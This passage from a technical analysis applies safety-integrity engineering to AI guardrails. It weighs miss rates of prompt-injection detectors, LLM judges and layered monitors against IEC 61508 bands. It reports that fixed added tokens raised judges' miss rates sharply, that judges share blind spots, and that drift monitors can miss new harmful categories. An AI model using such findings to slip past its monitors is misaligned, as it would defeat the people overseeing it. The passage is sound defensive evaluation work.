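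An average per user is reasonable only if harmful requests are spread evenly across users. Someone in crisis who sends ten requests about self-harm every day would get past the guardrail about once in ten days, or 0.004 times an hour, again hundreds of times the SIL 1 limit. If the harm falls on third parties, as when someone gets help with an attack, the service's total failure rate matters, because any user could harm them.

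Aviation engineers also have to consider the total risk across a fleet. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, calculate that with a catastrophic failure rate of one per billion flight hours, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10 percent chance of at least one catastrophic failure over 30 years.

A guardrail with a 1 percent miss rate is far outside SIL 1 or well inside SIL 3 depending on the denominator, so a miss rate alone cannot support a claim about an integrity level. The comparison with SIL 1 therefore doesn't prove that the guardrail is unsafe.

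### The limits of testing for very low failure rates

If an operator accepted the SIL 1 limit for the whole service, the guardrail would have to stop about 125 million harmful cases without a miss to demonstrate it at 95 percent confidence. At 10,000 harmful requests a day, the service would take 34 years to receive that many.

Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Waiting for a single failure would take more than a million years with one copy of the system, and 114 years with 10,000 copies. They allow one exception, for systems that rarely receive inputs but can be tested quickly. If such a system receives one input a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, the wait falls to 16 days.

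A tester can also run a guardrail quickly. At a tenth of a second each, 125 million tests would take 145 days on one machine, or three and a half hours on 1,000. But the tester would need 125 million independent harmful cases from the right profile, and a grader that makes almost no mistakes. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, looked back on their earlier paper and noted that fast computers had made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now concerned the test equipment and the means of judging the results. The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system and the evidence available, and they denied having set a fixed one, such as a PFD of 0.0001.

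Their 1993 paper gives a simple rule for judging any failure-free record. An observer with no prior knowledge who has seen a system run for some period without failure should give even odds that it will run for another period of the same length without failure. The rule also holds approximately for demands. After 2,995 failure-free tests, which support a PFD below 0.001, the odds are about even that the guardrail will stop all of the next 2,995 harmful requests, a number the service in the example receives in about seven hours.

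Finding and fixing faults does not avoid the problem. Littlewood and Strigini reproduce data from a command and control system that its developers repaired after each failure. After 40 failures, the estimated average time to the next one was 289 units, and testing had taken 22 times that long in total. After 130 failures, the estimate had risen to 1,054 units, but testing had taken 70 times that long. Developers find and fix the most frequent faults first, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the system less.

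According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, Part 3 of IEC 61508 recommends probabilistic testing, most strongly for validation at SIL 4, but Part 7 notes that ultra-high reliability is difficult to demonstrate this way.

### Conservative Bayesian inference

Assessors usually know something about a system before they test it. Evidence about the design, the developers or earlier versions may justify some confidence, and a Bayesian calculation can combine that evidence with the test results. However, the calculation needs a complete prior distribution, meaning a probability for every possible PFD, and few assessors can defend one.

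In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only a few beliefs instead of a full prior distribution. The method then uses the prior distribution consistent with those beliefs that gives the least support to the claim.

Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure, before testing, that a guardrail's PFD is at most 0.0001 and has no opinion about how the other 10 percent is distributed. The claim is that the PFD is at most 0.001. The least favorable prior puts the 90 percent exactly at 0.0001, the worst value that still fits the belief. It puts the 10 percent just above 0.001, where the claim is false but the guardrail is still very likely to pass each test. After n failure-free demands, the confidence in the claim is at least

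0.9 × 0.9999^n / (0.9 × 0.9999^n + 0.1 × 0.999^n)

This confidence reaches 95 percent after 830 demands, compared with 2,995 in the ordinary calculation, which uses no prior beliefs, although the two kinds of confidence differ slightly in meaning. If the assessor is only 50 percent sure at the start, the requirement rises to 3,270, more than in the ordinary calculation. Strong evidence from before the test can therefore reduce the testing needed, but a vague good impression helps little.

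Salako (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, extends the approach to the probability that the software will work without failure in future, which an operator is more likely to ask about. He derives the worst-case probability for a range of possible priors.

For guardrails, the difficulty is justifying the initial 90 percent. Under a formula from Littlewood and Strigini, if a developer's n earlier products all met their target and nothing else is known, the probability that the next one will is (n + 1) / (n + 2). To reach 90 percent, a developer would need eight successful earlier versions that were similar enough to the new one to count as evidence. Testing alone would have taken 29,956 failure-free cases per version to show that each had a PFD below 0.0001. That is about ten times as many as the new version needs without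 any prior belief.

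## Can published miss rates be read as diagnostic coverage?

Researchers and companies usually measure miss rates on fixed test sets, where nobody changes the inputs to get past the guardrail, so these figures should be among the most favorable available. Even so, a classifier can catch nearly everything in one set and less than a third in another.

### The same classifier on two kinds of violation

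Llama-Guard-3-8B is an open model from Meta that labels text as safe or unsafe. In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) tested it in July on two sets of cases involving AI agents. One set contained 60 proposed actions, some of which broke a policy. The other, from the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, contained 35 injected instructions and 97 harmless user requests.

| Test set | Violations flagged | Harmless cases blocked |
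|---|---|---|
| 60 curated agent actions | 85% | 9% |
| 35 injections and 97 harmless requests | 54% | 10% |

An operator who assumed that the 15 percent miss rate on the first set also held for the second would have expected about 5 misses among the 35 injections, but there were 16. The false-block rate hardly changed, so it would not have revealed the increase in misses. With only 35 cases, the true share flagged could be anywhere from about 38 to 70 percent, but that whole range is below the 85 percent flagged on the first set.

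Ray's explanation is that Llama-Guard-3 learned categories of harmful content, which only partly match the ways an agent can break a policy. For instance, a request to forward a file can be an injection without containing anything violent or hateful. The request is a violation because it came from someone other than the user.

Some of the 16 misses may therefore be cases that no classifier could recognize from the text it received. AgentDojo's labels depend on where an instruction came from, but this test supplied only the instruction. Ray also found that judges from seven vendors agreed with each other more than with these labels. In a separate experiment, Ray took the final tool call from each of 123 tasks and presented it twice, changing only whether the instruction came from the user or from untrusted tool output. A judge with 7 billion parameters gave the unauthorized version a higher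 risk score in 116 of the 123 pairs. A judge with 3 billion parameters did so in only 15 pairs and scored both versions equally in the rest. Knowing an instruction's source can thus help a classifier, but only if it receives that information and can use it.

An operator can try to keep the miss rate steady by adjusting the threshold for each kind of violation, but the false-block rate then varies. Ray set thresholds for a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 judge so that it would miss no more than 10 percent of violations. The judge then blocked 3 percent of harmless cases in the curated set, 32 percent in AgentHarm (176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks) and 94 percent in InjecAgent (62 harmful and 17 harmless instructions). The InjecAgent figure is rough because it is based on only 17 harmless cases, but the false-block rate still differs greatly between the sets.

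Small test sets also force a classifier to block more harmless requests to reach a low miss rate. On AgentDojo, Ray had only 17 or 18 violations for setting each threshold. With so few, a 10 percent target miss rate requires setting the threshold at the lowest score any violation received, so one violation that looks harmless can lower it. With Google's Gemma-2-9B as the judge, the resulting threshold missed about 1 percent of violations but blocked 78 percent of harmless requests. A 5 percent target requires at least 19 violations. With fewer, the method can only set a threshold that blocks everything, as it did for all 23 judges.

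Changes in wording can affect miss rates as much as changes in category. When Ray added the same 16 tokens (words or parts of words) to each of the 35 injections, the miss rate rose by 20 to 60 percentage points for 8 of 11 judges. Ray had fixed the tokens in advance and did not adjust them to any judge's responses.

### Prompt-injection detectors on four test sets

Results vary just as much among detectors built for prompt injection, although Llama-Guard-3 may have done poorly on injections because it is a general content filter. In their May 2026 study, Akinrele and Gowda trained several detectors on 694 prompts and tested them on four other sets, along with LLM Guard, an off-the-shelf scanner they did not retrain. The table shows the share of harmful prompts each detector caught when it blocked 5 percent of the harmless prompts in the same set.

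| Test set | Harmful / harmless prompts | DeBERTa | Word-frequency model | LLM Guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts from the training sources | 109 / 40 | 94% | 62% | 27% |
| Harmful requests and ordinary instructions | 384 / 384 | 52% | 28% | 21% |
| Injections and harmless prompts with suspicious wording | 339 / 339 | 60% | 54% | 0.3% |
| Standard injection benchmark | 1,993 / 1,993 | 29% | 15% | 33% |

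Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned DeBERTa, a pretrained language model, to detect harmful prompts. It caught 94 percent of those from its training sources but only 29 percent of those in the largest test set. LLM Guard did slightly better on that set but caught almost nothing when the harmless prompts contained suspicious words. A buyer who saw only one row of the results could therefore choose the wrong detector.

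If the operator can tolerate blocking only 1 percent of harmless prompts, DeBERTa's shares fall to 74, 34, 35 and 10 percent. The 74 percent figure is especially uncertain, because 1 percent of 40 harmless prompts is less than one prompt.

Retraining adds another source of variation. DeBERTa's results are averages over three versions, each trained on a different sample from the same sources. On the set with suspicious wording, the standard deviation across the versions was 37 percentage points, so the result for any one version could be far from the 60 percent average.

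The comparison also gives the detectors an advantage they would not have in service. For each set, Akinrele and Gowda chose the threshold that blocks 5 percent of that set's harmless prompts. An operator has to choose the threshold before the traffic arrives. If the traffic resembles a different row of the table, both the miss rate and the false-block rate will change.

### Recall in system cards

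OpenAI's July 2026 system card for GPT-5.6 gives an early recall figure of 93.5 percent on "key prompts" from red-teamers, people who test a system by trying to misuse it. The red-teamers were attempting six proxy tasks for dangerous biological work that future models might make possible. The figure covers OpenAI's safeguards together, so it is not the recall of any single classifier.

OpenAI reports the 93.5 percent figure without the number of prompts or a false-block rate. The figure could mean 29 of 31 prompts or 187 of 200. At 95 percent confidence, the first result would support a recall of at least 81 percent and the second at least 90 percent. These bounds assume that the prompts are a random sample of what attackers would send, but OpenAI chose them for their importance.

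The same card shows that a new model can change what a classifier has to catch. Without the monitors, GPT-5.6 Sol, the most capable model in the family, gave unsafe answers to 5.7 percent of severe biology prompts, up from 4.2 percent for GPT-5.5. The classifiers would therefore have about a third more unsafe answers to catch per severe prompt. The unsafe answers may also differ in kind, so the coverage measured with GPT-5.5 might not hold for GPT-5.6 Sol.

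For its September GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI built one group of tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, and it warns that the error rates do not represent average production traffic. It also says that policies, graders and datasets change over time, so readers should generally not compare scores across cards. A higher score on a later card could come from a better model, an easier test or a more lenient grader.

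Astra resisted 99.79 percent of indirect prompt injections in OpenAI's automated tests. This rate measures how often the model itself avoids the failure, not diagnostic coverage, which in the diagnostic mapping is the share of the remaining failures that a classifier catches. A model with the same resistance rate could have a classifier that catches none of the attacks that succeed.

### Estimating which verdicts are wrong

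In the safety-function mapping, diagnostic coverage is the share of a guardrail's misses that a further check detects. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (Sandoval and Topcu, August 2026) measures almost exactly this, without calling it diagnostic coverage.

Sandoval and Topcu add two small probes to an existing safety classifier, one for its "safe" verdicts and one for its "unsafe" verdicts. Each probe learns from labeled examples to estimate, from the classifier's internal numbers, the probability that a verdict conflicts with the operator's written policy. If the verdict is more likely wrong than right, the system reverses it. They use separate probes because the only possible error is missing harm after a "safe" verdict and blocking something harmless after an "unsafe" one. In all 60 of their comparisons, verdicts matched the policy more often with separate probes than with a shared one.

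Tests of the method covered three classifiers and two English datasets, PKU-SafeRLHF (16,422 items) and WildGuardMix (11,708 items). Each item is a single exchange between a user and a model.

| Classifier | Dataset | Share of its misses caught | Harmless items blocked, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3 | PKU-SafeRLHF | 70% | 4.9%, 8.0% |
| WildGuard | PKU-SafeRLHF | 38% | 12.0%, 6.7% |
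| Beaver | PKU-SafeRLHF | 81% | 1.8%, 8.8% |
| Llama-Guard-3 | WildGuardMix | 35% | 4.1%, 2.6% |
| WildGuard | WildGuardMix | 29% | 3.8%, 2.6% |
| Beaver | WildGuardMix | 55% | 0.5%, 2.8% |

Only two of the six shares reach 60 percent, the reference value for low diagnostic coverage in IEC 61508. The check is still worthwhile because it takes little compute and in three cases also reduced false blocks. If an operator could see only the final score, as with many hosted services, and not the classifier's internal numbers, the share of misses caught would be 9 to 49 percentage points lower.

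The probes can also extend a classifier to rules it never learned. Sandoval and Topcu added a clause that forbids an assistant from agreeing to help with a harmful request, even if the reply contains nothing harmful. Llama-Guard-3 and Beaver had not been trained on such a clause, and their recall on PKU-SafeRLHF was about 12 percentage points lower for it than for familiar rules. The probes reduced the gap to less than 2 points.

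These figures depend on the grader, GPT-5-Nano, a language model that applied the written policy. Its labels differed from the human labels on about 8 percent of the PKU-SafeRLHF items. After correction, Llama-Guard-3's labels differed from the grader's on 7.4 percent, so the remaining error is no larger than the disagreement between the grader and people. Sandoval and Topcu therefore scored the results again using the human labels. Agreement improved in four of the six combinations, which suggests that the probes learned something about harm as well as the tendencies of one grader.

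#### Watching for drift

The monitor also uses the probes' estimates to warn of changes in traffic. It counts how often the probes mark a verdict as doubtful and raises an alarm when doubtful verdicts stay more frequent than usual for long enough. It needs no new labels until the alarm sounds.

To test the monitor, Sandoval and Topcu withheld ten categories of harm from the probes' training. They then added one category at a time to recorded traffic, steadily increasing its share from zero to 30 percent over 19,000 items. The monitor raised an alarm in all 100 runs, typically when the new category had reached 11.5 percent of traffic. It also raised false alarms in 14 of 90 runs on unchanged traffic. The case for using the probes for detection alone is weak, because a standard test that uses only the classifier's scores also detected all 100 changes, slightly later, at 13.4 percent, with no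 false alarms.

When a typical alarm went off, about 420 items from the new category had already arrived. The classifier missed between 10.5 and 40.9 percent of such items in these experiments, depending on the category, so roughly 44 to 172 would already have got through. Because the alarm cannot stop the outputs that trigger it, it belongs with the proof tests in the worksheet, as an overnight review does.

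After an alarm, people label a few hundred recent items and the system refits the probes. The refitted probes met the acceptance standard in 79 of 100 cases within the labeling budget, and in 87 with all the available data. The standard was fairly lenient, since it allowed recall to fall by up to 5 percentage points from its earlier level, and the 300 labels used to check it gave a standard error of 3 to 7 points. Recall improved in only 44 of the 79 successful repairs.

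Counting harmful traffic as normal can also make the monitor miss later harmful categories. In a further experiment, Sandoval and Topcu introduced several new categories one after another and treated each as part of normal traffic once they had repaired the probes. Two of the five sequences ended when a later category, fraud in one case and material harm in the other, raised no alarm. Nobody labels the traffic without an alarm, so the operator cannot tell whether it is harmless or the monitor has missed a harmful category.

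Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, describe each safety layer by a contract: if the layer's inputs satisfy a stated assumption, the layer meets its guarantee with a stated probability. A coverage figure with a stated operational profile is a contract of this kind. One open problem they list is how such contracts should weaken as conditions drift.

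### Proving that a whole region is flagged

Tests can cover only the prompts that someone has collected, while a mathematical proof could in principle cover infinitely many inputs. Kezins, Ekka and colleagues attempted such a proof in *Beyond Red-Teaming* (May 2026). They trained three harmful-text classifiers, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and studied them on toxic statements about groups of people.

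Nobody can describe "all harmful prompts" precisely enough to prove anything about them, so Kezins and colleagues worked with the classifier's internal representation of each prompt, a long list of numbers that it produces before its final calculation. Each prompt becomes a point in a space with one dimension per number, and the proof is about a region of this space.

1. The researchers ran 10,000 toxic prompts from the ToxiGen dataset through each classifier and recorded the resulting points.
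2. They rotated the coordinates to follow the spread of the points, then drew the tightest box that contained them all.
3. They calculated the lowest score the classifier could give anywhere in the box.
4. If that score was above the threshold, the classifier would flag every point in the box. If not, they had found a counterexample.

The third step is easy because the classifier's final calculation is simple. It multiplies each coordinate by a weight, adds the results and a constant b, and converts the sum z into a score between 0 and 1. A larger sum always gives a higher score, so the lowest score in the box occurs where the sum is smallest:

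z_min = Σ min(wᵢ × lᵢ, wᵢ × uᵢ) + b

Here wᵢ is the weight for coordinate i, and lᵢ and uᵢ are the box's lower and upper limits for that coordinate. The minimum is always at a corner that uses the lower limit where the weight is positive and the upper limit where it is negative.

For example, suppose a classifier has two coordinates with weights 2 and −1, and b is zero. The box runs from 1 to 3 on the first coordinate and from 0 to 2 on the second. The lowest score in the box is at the corner (1, 2), where the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the score is 0.5. With a threshold of 0.48, the classifier therefore flags every point in the box. With a threshold of 0.80, that corner is a counterexample because the classifier doesn't flag it.

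Kezins and colleagues also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of points. As a less strict alternative, they fitted bell-shaped distributions to the points and calculated the share of each distribution above the threshold. The table compares these results with an ordinary test on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts, using the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error.

| Classifier | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts blocked | Box proof | Share of fitted distribution above threshold |
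|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 86 of 100 | 6 of 100 | Counterexample | 55% |
| GPT-2 | 85 of 100 | 25 of 100 | Counterexample | 90% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 of 100 | 3 of 100 | Counterexample | 80% |

No classifier passed the box proof, with one box or with several. The single box contains all 10,000 points, so its proof fails if even one toxic prompt scores below the threshold. Each classifier gave at least one prompt a score of 0.07 or less, far below its threshold, so the single-box proof was bound to fail. Running the classifiers on the 10,000 prompts would have revealed the same weakness.

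A perfect score on a small test can mean little. The Llama classifier caught all 100 harmful prompts in the ordinary test but missed others among the 10,000. This is possible because 100 cases without a miss support no stronger claim than a miss rate below about 3 percent.

The distribution method gives a percentage, which looks more like a coverage figure, but it is 31 percentage points lower than the ordinary test result for BERT and 5 points higher for GPT-2. The calculation is exact for the fitted distribution, but the real points might not follow that distribution. Lowering the threshold so that each classifier caught all 100 harmful test prompts raised the figure to 100 percent for BERT and 98 percent for GPT-2, but BERT then blocked 59 of the 100 harmless prompts and GPT-2 blocked 83.

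Even a successful proof would cover only the points in the region, which is much narrower than all harmful text. When the researchers built a box for the Llama classifier from 9,900 prompts and tried it on 100 new toxic ones, only 23 fell inside. A proof about that box would not have covered the other 77. It also would not cover other kinds of harm, such as weapons advice, unless the researchers included examples of them when drawing the region.

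The boxes can also be too large. GPT-2's box contained many harmless prompts, so a classifier that flagged everything in it would have a high false-block rate. Not every counterexample corresponds to a real prompt, because Kezins and colleagues have no way to turn a point back into text. Their method doesn't provide a miss rate, but it could still be useful for comparing versions of a classifier on a fixed set of regions, since the calculation takes almost no time.

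### From miss rates to the coverage bands

The last column below shows where some of the published results would fall in the IEC 61508 bands if a reader treated the share caught as diagnostic coverage. The bands are low from 60 percent, medium from 90 percent and high from 99 percent.

| Classifier and cases | Source | Share caught | Harmless cases blocked | Apparent band |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Guard-3-8B, curated actions | Ray | 85% | 9% | Low |
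| Llama-Guard-3-8B, injections | Ray | 54% | 10% | Below low |
| Gemma-2-9B, injections | Ray | 99% | 78% | High |
| DeBERTa, prompts from training sources | Akinrele and Gowda | 94% | 5% | Medium |
| DeBERTa, standard injection benchmark | Akinrele and Gowda | 29% | 5% | Below low |
| GPT-5.6 safeguards together, key biology prompts | OpenAI | 93.5% | Not given beside the figure | Medium |
| Llama-3.1-8B classifier, toxic statements | Kezins and colleagues | 100% | 3% | High |

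An assessor would accept neither of the "high" results. Gemma-2-9B reaches the band by blocking most harmless requests, and the Llama classifier's 100 test cases support a claim of only about 97 percent. More fundamentally, all seven figures are fractions of harmful inputs, whereas coverage in the diagnostic mapping is a fraction of the protected model's failures.

To count as diagnostic coverage, a published figure would have to come from a test in which the protected model had failed on every case. The mix of failures would have to match the mix in service, or the developer would have to publish separate results for each type of failure so that an operator could reweight them. The test would have to use the deployed version of the classifier at its deployed threshold, and nobody could have tuned that threshold to the test set. People would also have to check a sample of the grader's decisions,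 including cases it marked as harmless, to make sure that its errors did not dominate the result.

Another of Ray's experiments comes closer to this. An agent built on a small open model worked through 949 tasks containing injected instructions, first without a gate and then with one that checked each tool call at a fixed threshold. AgentDojo's own checks determined whether each attack succeeded. Using a judge of 3 billion parameters as the gate reduced successful attacks from 45 to 4, or by 91 percent, which would just reach the medium band. However, the gate blocked 78 percent of all tool calls, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 25 to 18 percent.

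A second gate used a judge with 7 billion parameters and a higher threshold. It blocked only 12 percent of calls, but 30 attacks still succeeded, one third fewer than without the gate. The reduction depended heavily on the agent's task. Successful attacks fell from 25 to 11 in tasks on the messaging service Slack and from 12 to 10 in banking. In travel booking, the judge never scored a call high enough to block it, so the change from 8 successful attacks to 9 is only variation between runs. An operator whose agent only booked travel would get no benefit from this gate, despite the overall reduction of one third.

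The formula for diagnostic coverage also leaves out what an agent does after a gate blocks an action. The agent tries something else, which may fail in a different way. Ray repeated 389 of the tasks and compared the outcomes one by one. Without a gate, 38 attacks succeeded. The second gate prevented 29 of these, which would be a coverage of 76 percent, but another 22 attacks succeeded only when the gate was present. Some of the 22 may be ordinary variation between runs, since the agent did not behave identically each time. If all 22 are counted, 31 attacks succeeded with the gate in place, a net reduction of only 18 percent. Hardware engineers can count detected failures as prevented ones because a watchdog timer that stops a faulty processor does not usually cause a new fault elsewhere. For a gate on an agent, a tester has to rerun the whole task with the gate in place and count every failure.

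## Can the miss rates of several layers be multiplied?

Few classifiers catch enough on their own, so operators run several safeguards together and expect each one to catch some of what the others miss. If two layers each miss 10 percent of harmful cases and their misses are independent, 1 percent of those cases get past both.

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) gives the most optimistic version of the argument. If safety techniques fail independently, each with probability 0.01, the probability that they all fail can be as low as 0.0000000001, which corresponds to five techniques. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, multiply the miss rates of guardrails in the same way. In their illustrative example, a model refuses 60 percent of direct prompt injections, an input classifier stops 70 percent and an output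 filter stops 50 percent, so 6 percent (0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5) get through.

Multiplication would also reduce testing. Showing that a guardrail's PFD is below 0.0001 takes 29,956 failure-free cases. If two layers were independent, an operator could instead test each on 299 failure-free cases, show that each has a PFD below 0.01, and multiply. But those 598 tests cannot show that the layers are independent, because independent layers with these PFDs would both miss the same case only about once in 10,000 cases. Butler and Finelli raised this objection to redundant software in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*. They argued that experiments cannot justify assuming independence at very low failure rates, and that the subjective arguments for it are too weak to make it an axiom.

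### The exact formula for two layers

If two layers judge the same cases, their joint miss rate is

P(both miss) = p₁p₂ + φ × √(p₁(1 − p₁) × p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates, and φ (phi) is the correlation between the misses. φ is 0 if the misses are unrelated, 1 if both layers miss exactly the same cases, and negative if each layer tends to catch what the other misses. The formula follows from the definition of correlation, so it holds regardless of how the layers work. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) point out in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* that multiplying the miss rates is the special case in which φ is 0.

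| Correlation φ | Both miss, if each layer misses 10% | Both miss, if each layer misses 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 0.11% |
| 0.4 | 4.6% | 0.41% |
| 1 | 10% | 1% |

A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the joint miss rate of the weaker layers but raises that of the stronger layers 11-fold. Multiplying the miss rates therefore becomes more misleading as the layers improve.

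Two layers can also have a low φ when one misses every case that the other misses. If the first layer misses 1 percent of cases and the second misses those same cases plus a further 9 percent, the second catches nothing that the first misses. Yet φ is only 0.30, because it can reach 1 only when the two miss rates are equal. With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs no longer determine the joint miss rate, so a tester has to count the cases that all the layers miss.

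### The beta factor in hardware

Hardware engineers have a simpler way to account for shared failures. The beta factor (β) is the fraction of a channel's failures that come from a cause which also disables the other channels, such as heat, vibration or a maintenance error. For two identical channels with a failure probability of p each, the joint probability is roughly

P(both fail) ≈ βp + ((1 − β)p)²

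The first term covers shared failures and the second covers separate failures that happen to coincide. According to exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems*, Part 6 of IEC 61508 gives values of 0.005 to 0.05 for programmable electronics and 0.01 to 0.1 for field equipment such as sensors and valves.

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.05, the two terms are 0.0005 and 0.00009, so the pair fails about six times as often as the 0.0001 that multiplication gives. A third identical channel would almost eliminate the second term but leave the first unchanged, so even this small beta keeps the failure rate from falling below 0.0005, however many copies are added.

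Engineers rarely have enough data to measure beta directly. *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation* (Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat) describes the alternative in IEC 61508, a checklist of 37 questions about eight kinds of defense against shared failures. Each answer has a score, and the total determines beta. A designer can therefore claim part of the benefit of redundancy without proving that failures are independent.

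### Why independently written programs fail together

Separate hardware channels tend to wear out at different times, but *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* warns that the success of redundant hardware does not automatically carry over to software. The software counterpart of a second channel is a second program that another team writes from the same specification.

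Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests, and the researchers then ran all 27 on one million random inputs.

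Of the 27 programs, 23 succeeded on more than 99.9 percent of inputs, including six that never failed. If failures had been independent, two or more programs should have failed together on about 126 inputs, but they did so on 1,255, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight programs failed together.

Some of the shared faults came from the same misunderstanding. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was the same as comparing the angles, which is untrue when numerical precision is limited. Others forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Students at different universities made some of the same mistakes, and in a questionnaire they named surprisingly similar parts of the problem as the hardest.

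The experiment involved one small program and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson did not claim that the result would hold for every application. They concluded that multiple versions may be less reliable than multiplication predicts, not that they are useless. Supporters of the technique attacked the work, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused these critics of describing it inaccurately.

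#### Some inputs are hard for every version

Eckhardt and Lee had published a model in 1985 that explains how programs can fail together even if their developers never communicate. Let θ(x) be the probability that a newly written version fails on input x. Two versions that separate teams write then both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

P(both fail) = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

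The variance is zero only if every input is equally difficult. Otherwise, the versions fail together more often than multiplication predicts, even though the teams worked independently.

Suppose each layer misses 5 percent of easy cases and 55 percent of hard ones, and a tenth of cases are hard. Each layer then misses 10 percent overall. Two layers both miss 3.25 percent of cases (0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.55²), but multiplying their overall miss rates gives only 1 percent.

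In 1989, Littlewood and Miller extended the model to versions that developers produce by different methods, which may find different inputs hard. The variance then becomes a covariance:

P(both fail) = (average of θA) × (average of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

The covariance can also be negative. If the second layer in the example also misses 10 percent of cases, but its hardest tenth of cases does not overlap with the first layer's, both layers miss only 0.75 percent of cases, compared with 1 percent if their misses were independent. Using a different method therefore helps only if different cases are hard for it, and a tester has to check whether they are.

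### Rules and judges on 1,119 agent actions

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, tested whether miss rates can be multiplied for gates that check an AI agent's actions before they run. One layer was a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The other four were LLM judges: OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. They judged 1,119 labeled actions, of which 560 should have been blocked. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the gates.

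The table covers the rules and the three Claude judges. An action counts as missed if the gate allowed it or only gave a warning.

| Pair | Missed by each alone | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed | Equivalent layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku and Opus | 59 and 59 | 6 | 29 | 1.32 |
| Haiku and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 43 | 1.28 |
| Opus and Sonnet | 59 and 95 | 10 | 49 | 1.21 |
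| Rules and Haiku | 75 and 59 | 8 | 9 | 1.94 |
| Rules and Opus | 75 and 59 | 8 | 7 | 2.06 |
| Rules and Sonnet | 75 and 95 | 13 | 10 | 2.13 |

Haiku and Opus each missed 10.5 percent of the actions. Multiplying their miss rates predicts that 1.1 percent of the actions would get past both, but 5.2 percent did. With the rules and Opus, 1.3 percent got past both, close to the predicted 1.4 percent.

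The counts for Haiku and Opus imply a correlation of

φ = (29/560 − (59/560)²) / (59/560 × 501/560) = 0.43

Of the 59 actions that at least one judge missed, both missed 29, which suggests a beta of 0.49. Some of these shared misses would have occurred by chance, and allowing for them in the beta formula lowers the estimate to 0.46. That is still more than four times the highest value that exida quotes for field equipment. Adding Sonnet as a third judge reduced the joint misses only from 29 to 26, whereas a layer with the same miss rate as Sonnet but independent misses would have left about 5.

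For the rules and Opus, the same ratio is 7 of 59, or 12 percent. The rules miss 13 percent of all the actions, so this ratio is not evidence of a common cause. But with only seven joint misses, the data are compatible with a joint miss rate of up to about 2.6 percent. Yang also ran formal tests for independence, and the rule pairs did not pass convincingly. He therefore claims only that he found no correlation between rules and judges, not that they are independent.

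#### Multiplication-equivalent layers

The last column of the table gives Yang's measure of what a stack is worth. It is the number of independent layers that would produce the observed joint miss rate, if each had the stack's typical miss rate:

n = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates, which for two layers is the square root of their product. For Haiku and Opus, g is 0.105 and n is ln(0.0518) / ln(0.105) = 1.32, so the second judge adds about a third of an independent layer.

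The lowest possible value is 1 only when the layers have equal miss rates. Yang also tested a crude list of 50 patterns, which missed 85.7 percent of the actions. A pair made up of this list and a judge would score at least 1.83, even if the list caught nothing that the judge missed. A score of 1.9 would be close to the minimum for this pair, but it could be mistaken for a sign of nearly two independent layers. Yang therefore reports the minimum next to each value.

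A high value doesn't make a layer useful either. The rules missed 52.9 percent of 87 actions involving cloud services and similar systems, which they were not designed for. Even if another layer had failed independently of the rules, they would still have missed about half of the actions it missed.

Improving one layer may not improve the stack. When Yang added a set of rules for cloud services, the rule layer's misses fell by a fifth, but a stack of any three judges plus the rules caught no additional cases because the judges had already caught every relevant case the new rules detected.

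Using judges from different companies did not solve the problem. Yang ran a fifth judge, from DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. Together, it and GPT-5.5 counted as only 1.26 layers. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) cites an experiment in which nine judges from seven model families amounted to roughly two independent votes. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) also reports correlated errors across providers and warns that running such checkers in series can't correct the errors they share.

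Yang estimates that difficult cases explain between 32 and 62 percent of the overlap between judges, depending on how he measures difficulty and counts misses. The rest may come from something the judges have in common, but the data do not show what it is.

#### Does an escalation count as a catch?

A gate could also return "review", which sends the action to a person. GPT-5.5 did this for 47 of the 560 actions. It missed 1.4 percent and was the most accurate judge if reviews count as catches, but it missed 9.8 percent and its accuracy was ordinary if they count as misses.

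Whether escalations counted as catches or misses also changed how much GPT-5.5 added to the three Claude judges. Adding it reduced their joint misses from 26 to 5 when escalations counted as catches, and from 32 to 19 when they counted as misses. Five of Yang's conclusions changed with the counting rule, and in all five, counting escalations as catches favored GPT-5.5.

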